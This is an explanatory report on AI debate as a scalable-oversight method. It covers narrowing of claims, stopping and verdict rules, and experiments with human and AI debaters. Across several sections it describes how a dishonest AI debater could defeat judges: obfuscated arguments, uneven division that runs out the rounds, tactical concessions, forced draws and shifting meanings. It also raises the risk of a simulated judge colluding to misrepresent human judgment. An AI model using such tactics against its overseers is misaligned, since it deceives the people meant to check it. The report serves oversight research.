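| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% |

The judge is instructed to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. This assumption is therefore safe only if conceding left the debater with at most an even chance of winning. Conceding a minor point is weak evidence that the objection would have succeeded.

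Adjusting the judge's instructions doesn't easily fix this, because debaters would adjust too. If the judge treated concessions of minor points as serious, an honest debater's chance of winning after one might fall from 95% to 60%. A debater with an 80% chance of defeating the objection would then contest it, and the debate could be decided by a point that hardly matters. If the judge instead gave little weight to all concessions, a dishonest debater could concede real errors with little effect on its chance of winning.

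The judge also can't learn much from a debater's failure to object to a claim. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that there are no obvious objections to the other claims that the judge would probably accept. But a debater with only 250 characters may leave out a good objection to make room for a better one.

Africa reported that AI debaters are often too eager to agree with their opponents, so a concession may reflect this tendency more than the model's view of the objection. Training them to be more aggressive might help, but he warned that it could also cause undesirable behaviour outside debates.

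The 2020 recursion payments discourage some objections that are unlikely to succeed. If a verdict is worth 20 points and a debater gives up one point to choose the next claim, the choice is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of winning by more than five percentage points. A false objection with a moderate chance of success would still be worthwhile.

A debater can also save an objection until the opponent can no longer answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes AI critics that learned to keep their most valuable criticism for the last turn. Policy debate forbids new arguments in the final speeches and gives the last speech to the side defending the proposal. Under the 2019 narrowing rules, debaters speak simultaneously, which removes the advantage of speaking last, but objections raised in the last round still go unanswered.

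A commenter on the post suggested two remedies. Debaters could pay for another round to answer a late objection, or the rules could allow new arguments only in response to new developments. The second remedy requires the judge to decide what counts as new and could exclude an honest objection that a debater noticed late.

### Playing for a draw

A debater who is likely to lose may do better by causing confusion and delay than by letting the judge reach a verdict. If a draw counts as half a win, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning would do five times as well by forcing a draw. Barnes and her colleagues feared that cross-examination might create new ways to force draws, such as asking endless questions about definitions. They planned to look for such strategies and change the rules to stop them, but had no general remedy.

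The 2020 update from Barnes and Christiano sets out rules against evasion, misleading inferences, shifting meanings and looping. It has no rule for interpreting tactical concessions and doesn't settle whether the cross-examination game has an equilibrium. Recursion payments penalize delay, but they don't help if a debater can confuse the judge without prolonging the debate. Barnes and colleagues also think a debater might defeat cross-examination by mixing evasion with inconsistency, if they never say anything definite enough to attack or contradict.

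A dishonest debater may not even need to break off or repeat the argument. Barnes once played both sides in a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was sure the distances would be equal if no energy were lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that water should squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

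A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and her colleagues didn't want to rely on that preference, since the judge would again be comparing two large arguments in an unfamiliar subject.

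## When should a debate stop dividing claims?

A debate should stop dividing claims when it reaches one that the judge can decide correctly. That point is hard to recognize because a judge can feel sure and still be wrong, and either debater may have reasons to stop early or keep going. Debate rules therefore rely on signs that are easier to observe, such as the number of rounds or whether the debaters still disagree.

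### Rules for ending a debate

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) treat the stopping rule as one of the debate designer's choices. They point out that a computer can end a debate after a set number of rounds, but a judge must decide when the debaters have nothing relevant left to say.

| The debate ends when | Example | How a dishonest debater might exploit the rule |
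|---|---|---|
| It reaches a fixed depth | Li and colleagues | Divide claims so slowly that the error stays hidden |
| No contested objection remains | Barnes and colleagues | Concede a serious objection and hope the judge gives it little weight |
| Neither debater will pay to continue | Barnes and Christiano | Pay to delay a verdict |
| The judge can decide the claim, so the opponent resigns | Irving and colleagues | Refuse to resign |

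Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debate ends as soon as either of the first two rules in the table applies. The prime-counting debate ended because no contested objection remained.

In an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), every debate lasts three rounds. The AI debaters may not concede, so the debate continues even if one of them has run out of good arguments.

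Irving and colleagues consider a claim ready to judge when the opponent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. But if debaters are rewarded only for winning, a losing debater has no reason to resign. Recursion payments give that debater a reason to stop.

### How many divisions does an argument need?

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, the judge can check only 10, and the defender divides each claim into three equal parts. A claim covers about 14 steps after six divisions and about five after seven, so the debate needs seven levels.

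If an argument has N steps, the judge can check c of them, and each claim is divided into q equal parts, the debate needs the smallest depth d for which q^d is at least N/c. Here N/c is 1,000 and q is 3, so the debate needs a depth of 7, since 3^6 is only 729 and 3^7 is 2,187.

The estimated number of levels grows slowly as the argument gets longer. An argument of 100,000 steps would need nine levels instead of seven. But the extra two matter, because a debate that stopped after seven would leave the judge with about 46 steps.

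If the defender halves the remaining steps each time, as in an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, getting from 10,000 steps to a single step takes 14 divisions. If the judge can check 10 steps, the debate can stop after 10 divisions.

### Using up the rounds

These estimates assume equal parts, but a dishonest defender can divide the argument unevenly. In the 10,000-step argument, they could offer two subclaims of 10 steps each and put the other 9,980 steps, including the error, in a third. If they do the same in every round, the disputed claim still covers 9,860 steps after seven divisions. The challenger may know where the error is and choose the right subclaim every time, but the debate ends before they can show the error to the judge.

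For example, the defender might claim that a data analysis was sound because the file opened correctly, the column headings were right, and the rest of the analysis was sound. In the next round, they could divide "the rest of the analysis" in the same way. Each division is logically valid, so the challenger can't object to the inference.

Li and colleagues' sensitivity check wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a conclusion that needs all three of its subclaims has a sensitivity of 3, which is below the limit of 4 in the earlier examples. Their theorem avoids the problem by defining a leaf as a claim that a single human judgment settles. A real debate would need a way to ensure that the last claim fits this definition.

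Kovařík and Carey study stalling in a simpler kind of debate, in which each statement reveals one true fact and the judge draws the correct conclusion from everything revealed. They prove that the correct answer wins if each debater can make at least as many statements as there are relevant facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. If the debate is shorter, the judge's answer can be badly wrong.

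Suppose the question is whether an even number of 11 switches are on, and each debater can make 10 statements. The honest debater reveals whether each of 10 switches is on or off. The dishonest debater uses all 10 statements to describe the weather. If the last switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge has no reason to prefer either answer, so the dishonest debater gets a draw instead of a loss.

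### Making slow division unprofitable

Two rules might prevent a defender from using up the rounds. Neither comes from a published protocol; both are the author's inference.

One rule would limit each subclaim to a fixed share of the claim above it. The designer could then calculate how many levels the debate needs even if the defender divides claims as unevenly as the rule allows.

| Largest share a subclaim may cover | Levels needed to get from 10,000 steps to 10 |
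|---|---|
| One-third | 7 |
| One-half | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 18 |
| Nine-tenths | 66 |

A limit of one-half would add only three levels and still allow some variation in size. The halving method in Brown-Cohen and colleagues already satisfies this limit. An honest defender with a naturally uneven argument could often combine the small parts and split the large one.

The rule requires a way to measure a claim's size, which is easy for a computation or a range of numbers. But nobody can say what fraction of the claim "the analysis was sound" is covered by "the sample was representative". A defender who supplies the estimates can understate the size of the part that contains the error.

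Under the other rule, the defender would lose if the debate reached its limit without producing a claim the judge could decide, so dividing claims slowly would hurt the defender. This would extend Li and colleagues' rule that a defender loses immediately for proposing a division that the agreed method doesn't allow.

If the defender loses when the judge still cannot decide a claim at the division limit, a dishonest challenger can win without finding an error. Suppose the limit is seven, and an honest argument has many branches that need seven divisions and one that needs nine. The challenger can win by choosing the longest branch. An honest defender would have to fit every branch within the limit, and some true claims may have no argument that short. The challenger would also benefit from persuading the judge that a clear claim was too difficult to decide.

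The rule would be hard to apply to Barnes and colleagues' 2019 debates, because both sides support a position in every round. If the last round is about an objection, the debater who raised it also has a position to defend, so the debates would need a way to determine who loses when the judge can't decide whether either position is right.

Using both rules would reduce these problems where size is measurable. With a limit on each subclaim's share, an honest defender would know how many levels to plan for, and the penalty would remove the advantage of dividing slowly.

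### The cost of extra levels

A designer could set a generous depth limit to guard against uneven division, but longer debates are harder to judge. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on a debate. Their character limits allow up to 1,000 characters, or about 180 words, in a full round.

At 240 words a minute, reading seven full rounds takes just over five minutes. Fourteen rounds take about ten and a half minutes, which is over the time limit before the judge has thought about any of the claims. Judges could skim the earlier rounds, but they might then misunderstand the last claim.

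Barnes and colleagues also expected ambiguity to increase when debaters separated a small claim from its context. Suppose each division has an independent 3% chance of changing the meaning of an important term. The chance of at least one change would be about 19% over seven divisions and 35% over fourteen.

Extra levels also weaken the signal in protocols whose guarantees shrink with depth. With a sensitivity ρ of 4, the lower bound on the chance of catching a false claim after d levels, ρ^-d, falls from one in 64 at three levels to one in 16,384 at seven, so each unnecessary level could require four times as many debates. The guarantee in prover-estimator debate shrinks at the same rate.

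Li and colleagues usually assume that the depth grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so the number of debates needed grows as a power of the length. If the depth grew in proportion to the length, the number of debates would grow exponentially.

More divisions can also help a dishonest debater spread errors thinly when the challenger has to guess where the errors are. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which both debaters know the total for a large range but can count exactly only within small ranges. The debaters have to estimate the count for any range in between.

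Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by 1,000 and divides the excess evenly between the two halves of the range at every level. The honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, so it chooses at random. Each choice leaves about half the remaining excess in the disputed range. After 10 divisions, an excess of about one remains. If it takes 20 divisions to reach a range small enough to count, that range has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error. A judge or debater who could count larger ranges would have a better chance of finding an error, because the debate could stop sooner.

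### What counts as a smallest step?

Theoretical protocols can set in advance how many times a claim will be divided because they define the smallest step. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' halving example, the smallest step is one step of a computation. In ordinary language, the smallest useful step depends on the judge. A physicist may accept without further argument that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, while another judge may need several more subclaims to see why.

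The AI system with learned shortcuts in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is a middle case. Each of its 1,000 steps expanded into 1,000 that a person could judge, but there could be more levels in between. Adding a third level of the same size increases the debaters' written argument from 2,000 to 3,000 steps and the full argument from a million to a billion. To set the limit correctly, designers would need to know how many levels separate the system's shortcuts from steps a person can judge.

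When Barnes and Christiano wrote honest arguments for their physics puzzles, the argument trees grew large before they were finished. Two of the trees had about 30 claims each when less than half of either was complete. A tree for a puzzle about three icebergs had more than 20 claims, but only one branch had reached a leaf.

The researchers thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one claim in the iceberg tree, because they hadn't worked out which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The debater would have had to reorganise that part of the argument to cover gravity and buoyancy from both water and air. A depth limit can therefore hurt an honest debater who chose a poor division early, even if the conclusion is true.

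Dividing a claim doesn't always make it simpler. In Barnes and Christiano's logical example, each division produces longer statements, and the defender can keep dividing for as many levels as the rules allow. The debate has no natural smallest claim at which it must stop, and each new statement isn't obviously a fixed fraction of the previous one.

Designers can instead test several depths and see which works best. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) does this for a system in which AI critics look for limitations that a scientific paper doesn't mention. A moderator can turn a criticism that survives debate into more specific follow-up claims. The system allows only one level of follow-ups, because deeper levels found few more limitations and made the findings substantially less precise. It explores many branches to find criticisms, so its best depth may not suit a debate that follows one branch to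 reach a verdict.

### What the judge knows when the debate ends

Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge's instructions depend on why the debate ended. If no contested objection remained, the judge should assume that conceded objections would probably have succeeded and that there were no obvious, convincing objections to the other claims.

If the debate ended at the depth limit, the judge doesn't receive those two instructions. Debaters can still raise objections in the last round, but the rules no longer require them to concede or contest, so the judge can't tell from an unanswered objection whether the opponent could have answered it. The judge has to rule on the last claim and its objections as they stand, even if the claim still covers 9,860 steps.

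## How should a judge rule on a final claim that cannot be checked?

When a wrong answer could do harm, a judge who can't check the final claim should treat the defender's case as unproven. This rule stops the judge from accepting false claims that merely sound convincing, but also from accepting true claims that nobody can prove to that judge. Other rules let the judge accept more true claims but are easier for a dishonest debater to exploit.

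### Why some final claims stay uncheckable

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 people who received a survey replied, and a debate about the results narrows to the claim that the people who didn't reply would have answered much like those who did. The claim is short, but it can't be checked because nobody has the missing answers. A statistician who knows similar surveys might give it an 80% chance of being true. A judge without that experience couldn't estimate the chance, and dividing the claim further wouldn't supply the experience.

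The wording is also a problem. "Much like" could mean within two percentage points or within ten, and cross-examination can't settle the matter if the original question was vague.

Some knowledge comes from observation and has no argument behind it. Barnes and colleagues tried a puzzle about a slinky, a loose toy spring. Videos showed clearly what the slinky did, but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation of why. The debaters could only have told the judge that it happens, and the researchers didn't expect debate to work for such questions.

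The final claim may also be a value judgment. Two debaters can agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about whether a 2% risk of serious side effects is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments from their safety case. Differences in worldview are harder to exclude. A commenter on the obfuscated arguments report gave the example of an atheist and a believer. The atheist objects that a god able to create life would also need an explanation, and the believer replies that God is perfectly simple and needs none. Both positions are nearly self-consistent, so even after the dispute was narrowed, the judge would have to rule by their own philosophy.

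### What each verdict rule rewards

| Verdict rule | Ruling on the survey claim | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better-supported side | For whoever made the stronger case | Sounding convincing |
| Assume one debater is wholly honest | Against anyone caught lying | Avoiding visible lies |
| Put the burden on the defender | Unproven | Making claims the judge can verify |
| Declare a draw | No winner | Making the claim uncheckable, if you expect to lose |
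| Score stated probabilities | Points for accuracy | Predicting whatever decides the score |

Choosing the better-supported side is the most natural rule and the easiest to exploit. A dishonest debater could cite three surveys in which late repliers matched early ones and leave out five in which they didn't, and a judge who doesn't know the field won't notice. Barnes and Christiano warn that when nobody knows the right answer, any system of rewards is likely to favour what sounds plausible to supervisors over what the AI system believes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

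### Assuming that one debater is honest

Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge can look for dishonesty, which is easier than judging the final claim itself. If one debater never lies or misleads, strong evidence that the other has done so is enough to decide the debate. Suppose the defender of the survey claim says that 60% of people replied, but the report gives 40%. The judge can check that figure and rule against the defender without forming a view about the missing answers.

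The assumption doesn't have to be true if honesty is the winning strategy. Suppose the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. Two honest debaters who face each other will each win half the time, so one who switches to lying will win less often.

Rulings between two liars can affect training, because both debaters may be dishonest at the start. Suppose honesty beats a certain lie 60% of the time, but a second lie beats the first lie 90% of the time. A debater training against the first lie would gain more by learning the second lie than by becoming honest. Barnes and her co-authors acknowledged that they hadn't fully worked out how the assumption would affect machine learning.

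Honest debaters also make mistakes. Suppose an honest debater makes a visible mistake in 5% of debates and a dishonest one in 40%, independently. When only one of them makes a mistake, a judge who always rules against that debater will rule against the honest one 7% of the time. In 57% of all debates neither makes a visible mistake, and the judge still has to rule on the uncheckable claim.

The rules also let the judge accept whatever the debaters agree on. This is risky if both are copies of one system, because they may share a false belief, and the judge will never see it disputed if neither debater questions it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI outputs may be more correlated than people's work because models share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

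### Scoring 98% against 99.99%

Barnes and Christiano's earlier example shows why picking a winner after the outcome is known rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater who says 98% loses 98 debates out of 100 to one who exaggerates to 99.99%.

A logarithmic score instead gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened.

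| Outcome | Chance | Honest score | Exaggerator's score | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | +5.298 |

The honest debater's average lead is 0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298, or about 0.086. In general, if the true chance is p and the other debater says q, the average lead of a debater who says p is

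p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p, so no misstatement pays on average.

The lead comes entirely from the rare false claims. Over 34 or fewer claims like this one, probably none is false, so the exaggerator is more likely than not to be ahead. The score is therefore much better suited to training, which uses many debates, than to judging a single debate.

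Scoring also requires an outcome, and nobody ever learns whether the survey claim is true. Developers could use the judge's own probability instead, but the judge would have to be very precise. The largest disagreement at a leaf in the OpenAI example trees was about 100% against 96%. If the honest debater's "about 100%" means 99.99%, the honest debater gets the better logarithmic score only when the judge is more than 99.3% sure of the claim. That fits Barnes and Christiano's estimate that the judge often needs to be at least 99% sure. A score based on squared errors would lower the threshold to 98%, but most people still couldn't judge the claim that precisely.

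The judge can't dismiss a 4% chance that a claim is false, because small chances of error compound. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, each with a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%.

Scoring against a judge's ruling also trains debaters to predict the judge. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, the payoff depends on the difference between the ruling, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimator's probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, but judges unfamiliar with the subject would accept it only 70% of the time. An estimator that gives 98% loses 0.28 on average to a prover that challenges this as too high. An estimator that gives 70% loses nothing on average, so training favours the judges' acceptance rate over the claim's actual probability.

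### Putting the burden on the defender

The 2019 rules effectively put the burden of proof on the challenger, since an argument stood unless the challenger could show a flaw in it. Debaters can exploit this with obfuscated arguments. Moving the burden to the defender stops them, but has a drawback that depends on how much proof the judge demands.

Suppose a judge accurately estimates that, of 300 final claims, 100 have a 95% chance of being true, 100 have an 80% chance, and 100 have a 60% chance.

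| Confidence the judge requires | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 0 |
| 75% | 25 | 60 |
| 90% | 5 | 140 |
| 99% | 0 | 235 |

The strictest standard accepts no false claims because it accepts no claims. A true claim about the missing survey answers, rated at 80%, would fail the 90% standard no matter how honestly the defender argued. If the debaters know the standard, a dishonest defender will look for false claims that judges rate above it, so the figures in the middle column are optimistic.

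A judge's rejection of a claim should mean only that the defender hasn't proved it. "This system is safe" and "this system is dangerous" may both fail a 90% standard of proof. If developers treated every rejected claim as false, their conclusion about the system would depend on which claim was debated.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out the same trade-off for a person who can make several small checks. Each passed check multiplies a running total of evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the total reaches a preset threshold. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out first. Suppose each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim, and the person makes a mistake on one check in 20, which at worst passes a false claim or fails a true one. The person then needs five passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below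 5%, and a true claim with a reliable defender is accepted at least 77% of the time. To keep that chance below 0.1%, the person needs 11 passed checks, and the true claim is accepted at least 57% of the time.

These numbers depend on checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. In the paper's example, an organiser can check a conference schedule by picking a requirement at random and comparing two entries. The survey claim has no such check, so the person would always reject it under this rule.

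Prover-estimator debate also puts the burden on the defender, so it rejects fragile arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims. In one debate, a single hidden error makes the argument false, and an honest estimator gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. In another, every subclaim is true, but a dishonest estimator pretends there is one hidden error and gives the same 99%. The prover can pick any subclaim and say that 99% is too low, but in the true argument this earns only one percentage point, before the protocol scales the reward.

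Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, so it rejects both. It therefore rejects a true claim if the prover has no more robust argument for it.

### Declaring a draw

If the judge can call a draw, they don't have to guess, and an honest defender doesn't lose just because the judge knows too little to check the claim. But a debater who is losing then has a reason to make the final claim uncheckable.

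Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the judge scores an uncheckable debate as a draw, worth 0. If the honest debater wins 90% of the debates that the judge can decide, it averages 0.8 points when every debate is checkable. If the opponent learns to make 80% of debates uncheckable, the average falls to 0.16, and developers would need about 12 times as many debates to measure the honest debater's advantage with the same relative precision. If the opponent could make every debate uncheckable, wrong answers would earn as much as right ones, and training would not favor the truth.

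Discarding undecided debates avoids rewarding debaters for a draw, but it biases the training data towards questions that judges already find easy. A system could become reliable on those questions without learning to be honest on harder ones.

### Which errors averaging removes

Judges make some mistakes at random, perhaps because they are tired or misread a sentence. If 15 independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 95% of the time.

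Now suppose the same judges share a bias that affects one claim in five. Each judge is right 40% of the time on those claims and 77.5% of the time on the others, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%.

| Number of judges | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 84% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

When the judges share a bias, the larger panel does worse than the smaller one. Adding judges makes the majority almost certain to be right on claims the bias doesn't affect and almost certain to be wrong on claims it does. If a dishonest debater can steer every debate to an affected claim, a panel of 15 judges reaches the right majority verdict 21% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2%.

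Training tends to lead AI systems to claims that a judge cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is one likely source of shared mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in overseeing AI.

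Selecting judges carefully removes some errors but not others. Barnes and Christiano got poor judgments from online workers, partly because the workers were inattentive or reasoned badly. They introduced a test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept the debate questions hard for the judges. The test therefore screened out careless workers but deliberately kept people who didn't know physics, who often share the same misconceptions.

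In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving models a judge as a function that gives a probability for each possible answer. A debate procedure can handle the randomness in the judge's answers by asking the same question enough times. Repetition only shows which answer people usually give, so questions on which that answer is wrong need a separate safeguard.

Training doesn't need a panel of 15 for every debate, because random errors also average out across debates. If single judges favour the honest side more often than not, honest debaters receive more reward in the long run. Someone relying on one answer can't average across debates and may still want the panel.

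### What the 2025 safety case requires of human input

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues assume that random errors cancel out during training and ask developers to limit systematic ones. Developers would train a model to simulate human judges, so they would have to show that people make only small systematic errors about the truth and that the model makes only small systematic errors in predicting what people would say.

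For the first, Buhl and her co-authors suggest trial debates. In mathematics, developers could compare people's rulings with known answers, though people might judge less well in subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how small the errors need to be. In a comment to Irving, Wei Dai similarly asked how to choose the assumed rate of human error.

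The main worry about the simulation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. A simulated judge doesn't need superhuman abilities, so developers might use tests of deception and strategic reasoning to show that it can't do this.

The sketch also applies a strict burden of proof to the research papers that its AI agent produces. Developers would hold several debates about each paper and use it only if it passed every one. If the debates are independent, and a sound paper passes each one 95% of the time and a false paper 30% of the time, then the sound paper passes all ten debates about 60% of the time and the false one about six times in a million. But a false paper that exploits a bias in the judges might also pass each debate 95% of the time, and then ten debates would not distinguish it from the sound one.

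Buhl and her co-authors expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They hope to improve it with better tools for judges, better selection of judges, and rules that let debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. But a dishonest debater could use such a rule to block a claim it expected to lose, so the debate would need a reliable way to decide which objections to the judge's competence are justified.

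## Has narrowing been tested with people and AI models?

Researchers have tried narrowing with people and, on a small scale, with AI models, but the published results don't show how much it helps. OpenAI's trials with people led to better rules but didn't produce an overall accuracy figure. A 2026 attempt to train AI models under a narrowing protocol failed, probably because the models were too weak to debate this way. Other recent experiments with AI debaters don't use narrowing, and the judge rules on a whole answer.

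### OpenAI's physics debates

In 2019 and 2020, Barnes and colleagues ran what appears to be the longest published test of narrowing with people. One expert honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who didn't know the subject chose between them. The researchers wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument would settle. They had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but they preferred physics because the judge had to follow unfamiliar concepts, which seemed closer to the difficulty of supervising an expert AI system.

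The researchers first planned a conventional measurement, in which online workers would read many transcripts and judge them. The workers' accuracy would be compared with how often judges were right before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which might be correct or incorrect. The researchers gave this up because the workers rushed and because the debates were unreliable even with careful judges.

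Barnes and Christiano set a target of more than 90% accuracy within 10 minutes. They also wanted everyone involved to feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage. This high target let them spot a failing format quickly, without a large statistical comparison. In the 2020 trials, they also screened judges, accepting careful reasoners who still made mistakes in easy physics.

Narrowing the debate made it harder to dodge questions, but dishonest debaters then shifted the meanings of their words. Adding cross-examination to the rules dealt with that but exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments.

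Barnes and her co-authors thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave examples instead of numbers. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They knew of no easier way to find the flaw in any of them than to look at every claim.

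Neither report gives a pooled accuracy figure, so readers can't tell whether judges ever reached 90% accuracy or how much narrowing contributed. The researchers tested the rules mostly on themselves and looked for ways to break them. This is a sensible way to improve the rules, because one convincing failure shows that a dishonest debater can beat them, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

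Later experiments with people measured accuracy but had no narrowing rule. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two turns of debate about long stories and found no significant improvement. The later study with university debaters found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about that work, adds that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates. The debaters could quote the story, but no rule made the verdict depend on a single quotation.

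### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Under their rules, the prover narrows the debate by picking a subclaim in each round, and a stronger AI model rules on the last one.

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both debaters were copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Other runs used versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as judges, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority answer.

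Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (counted as 1 or 0). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behavior. They rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

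Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed close to 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's estimates were all near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

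In the abstract, Guan and Hou say that the models settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or reaching outcomes that gave the judge no useful information. Their measurements better support the second description. The prover's behaviour barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator. The estimator answered 50% to everything, which is uninformative whether or not the incentives are sound.

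Guan and Hou also argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, not just from the models' size. That may be true, but this experiment can't establish it. The prover received an update only every fifth iteration, so it got 20 in a run of 100. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 iterations took four days. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow argument trees and noisy rulings on the final claims as limitations. They also built no questions with deliberately hidden errors, so the debates never tested the protocol on obfuscated arguments.

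They propose smaller next steps than another full training run. They would first check that the rulings on final claims are consistent, then collect subclaims that really support their parent claims, and train the estimator on those before running it against a prover. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only after that.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests debate without a narrowing rule. One AI model, the proposer, answers a question. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and both make further speeches. A weaker model judges whether the proposer's answer is correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

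The study compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. The main measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, although one of those gains fell from 14 to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no detectable difference in the other two pairings.

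Removing the rebuttals, which left only the answer and the critic's opening, also made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. The same team's June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added maths and reported on eight settings.

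| Subject | Debater and judge | With rebuttals | Without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 |
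| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 |

Debates with rebuttals scored higher in four settings and lower in the other four.

Part of debate's advantage over consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, comes from how badly judges do in consultancy. In the gpt-oss maths setting, the judge scored 0.682 with consultancy, 0.746 with debate, and 0.750 when it saw the answer without any speeches. The proposer's speeches had misled the judge, and adding a critic only brought the score back to about what it was without speeches.

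A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in more even proportions, so it might overstate the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues then reported ordinary accuracy. Debate raised it by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five settings they count as successes, so debate still helped by this measure, though sometimes only a little. The same commenter said the format sounded more like giving a grader extra help than like adversarial debate, because the critic may simply agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial.

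The researchers also suspect that the judges were mostly following the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But it also fits the transcripts of the two pairings that didn't benefit, in which judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. The debates never narrowed to one line of a program for the judge to check.

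### Choosing the answers that win

Verdicts on ordinary answers don't show what happens when a model learns to please the judge. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, published an approximation of that learning process that takes little compute. A critic may attack any part of an answer, so these debates aren't narrowed either. In some versions, the proposer may reply.

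In this method, called best-of-N, a model writes several answers to the same question. The researchers keep the one that does best with the judge, then check whether it is correct. If the judge has a blind spot, choosing from more answers makes it more likely that the winning answer benefits from it.

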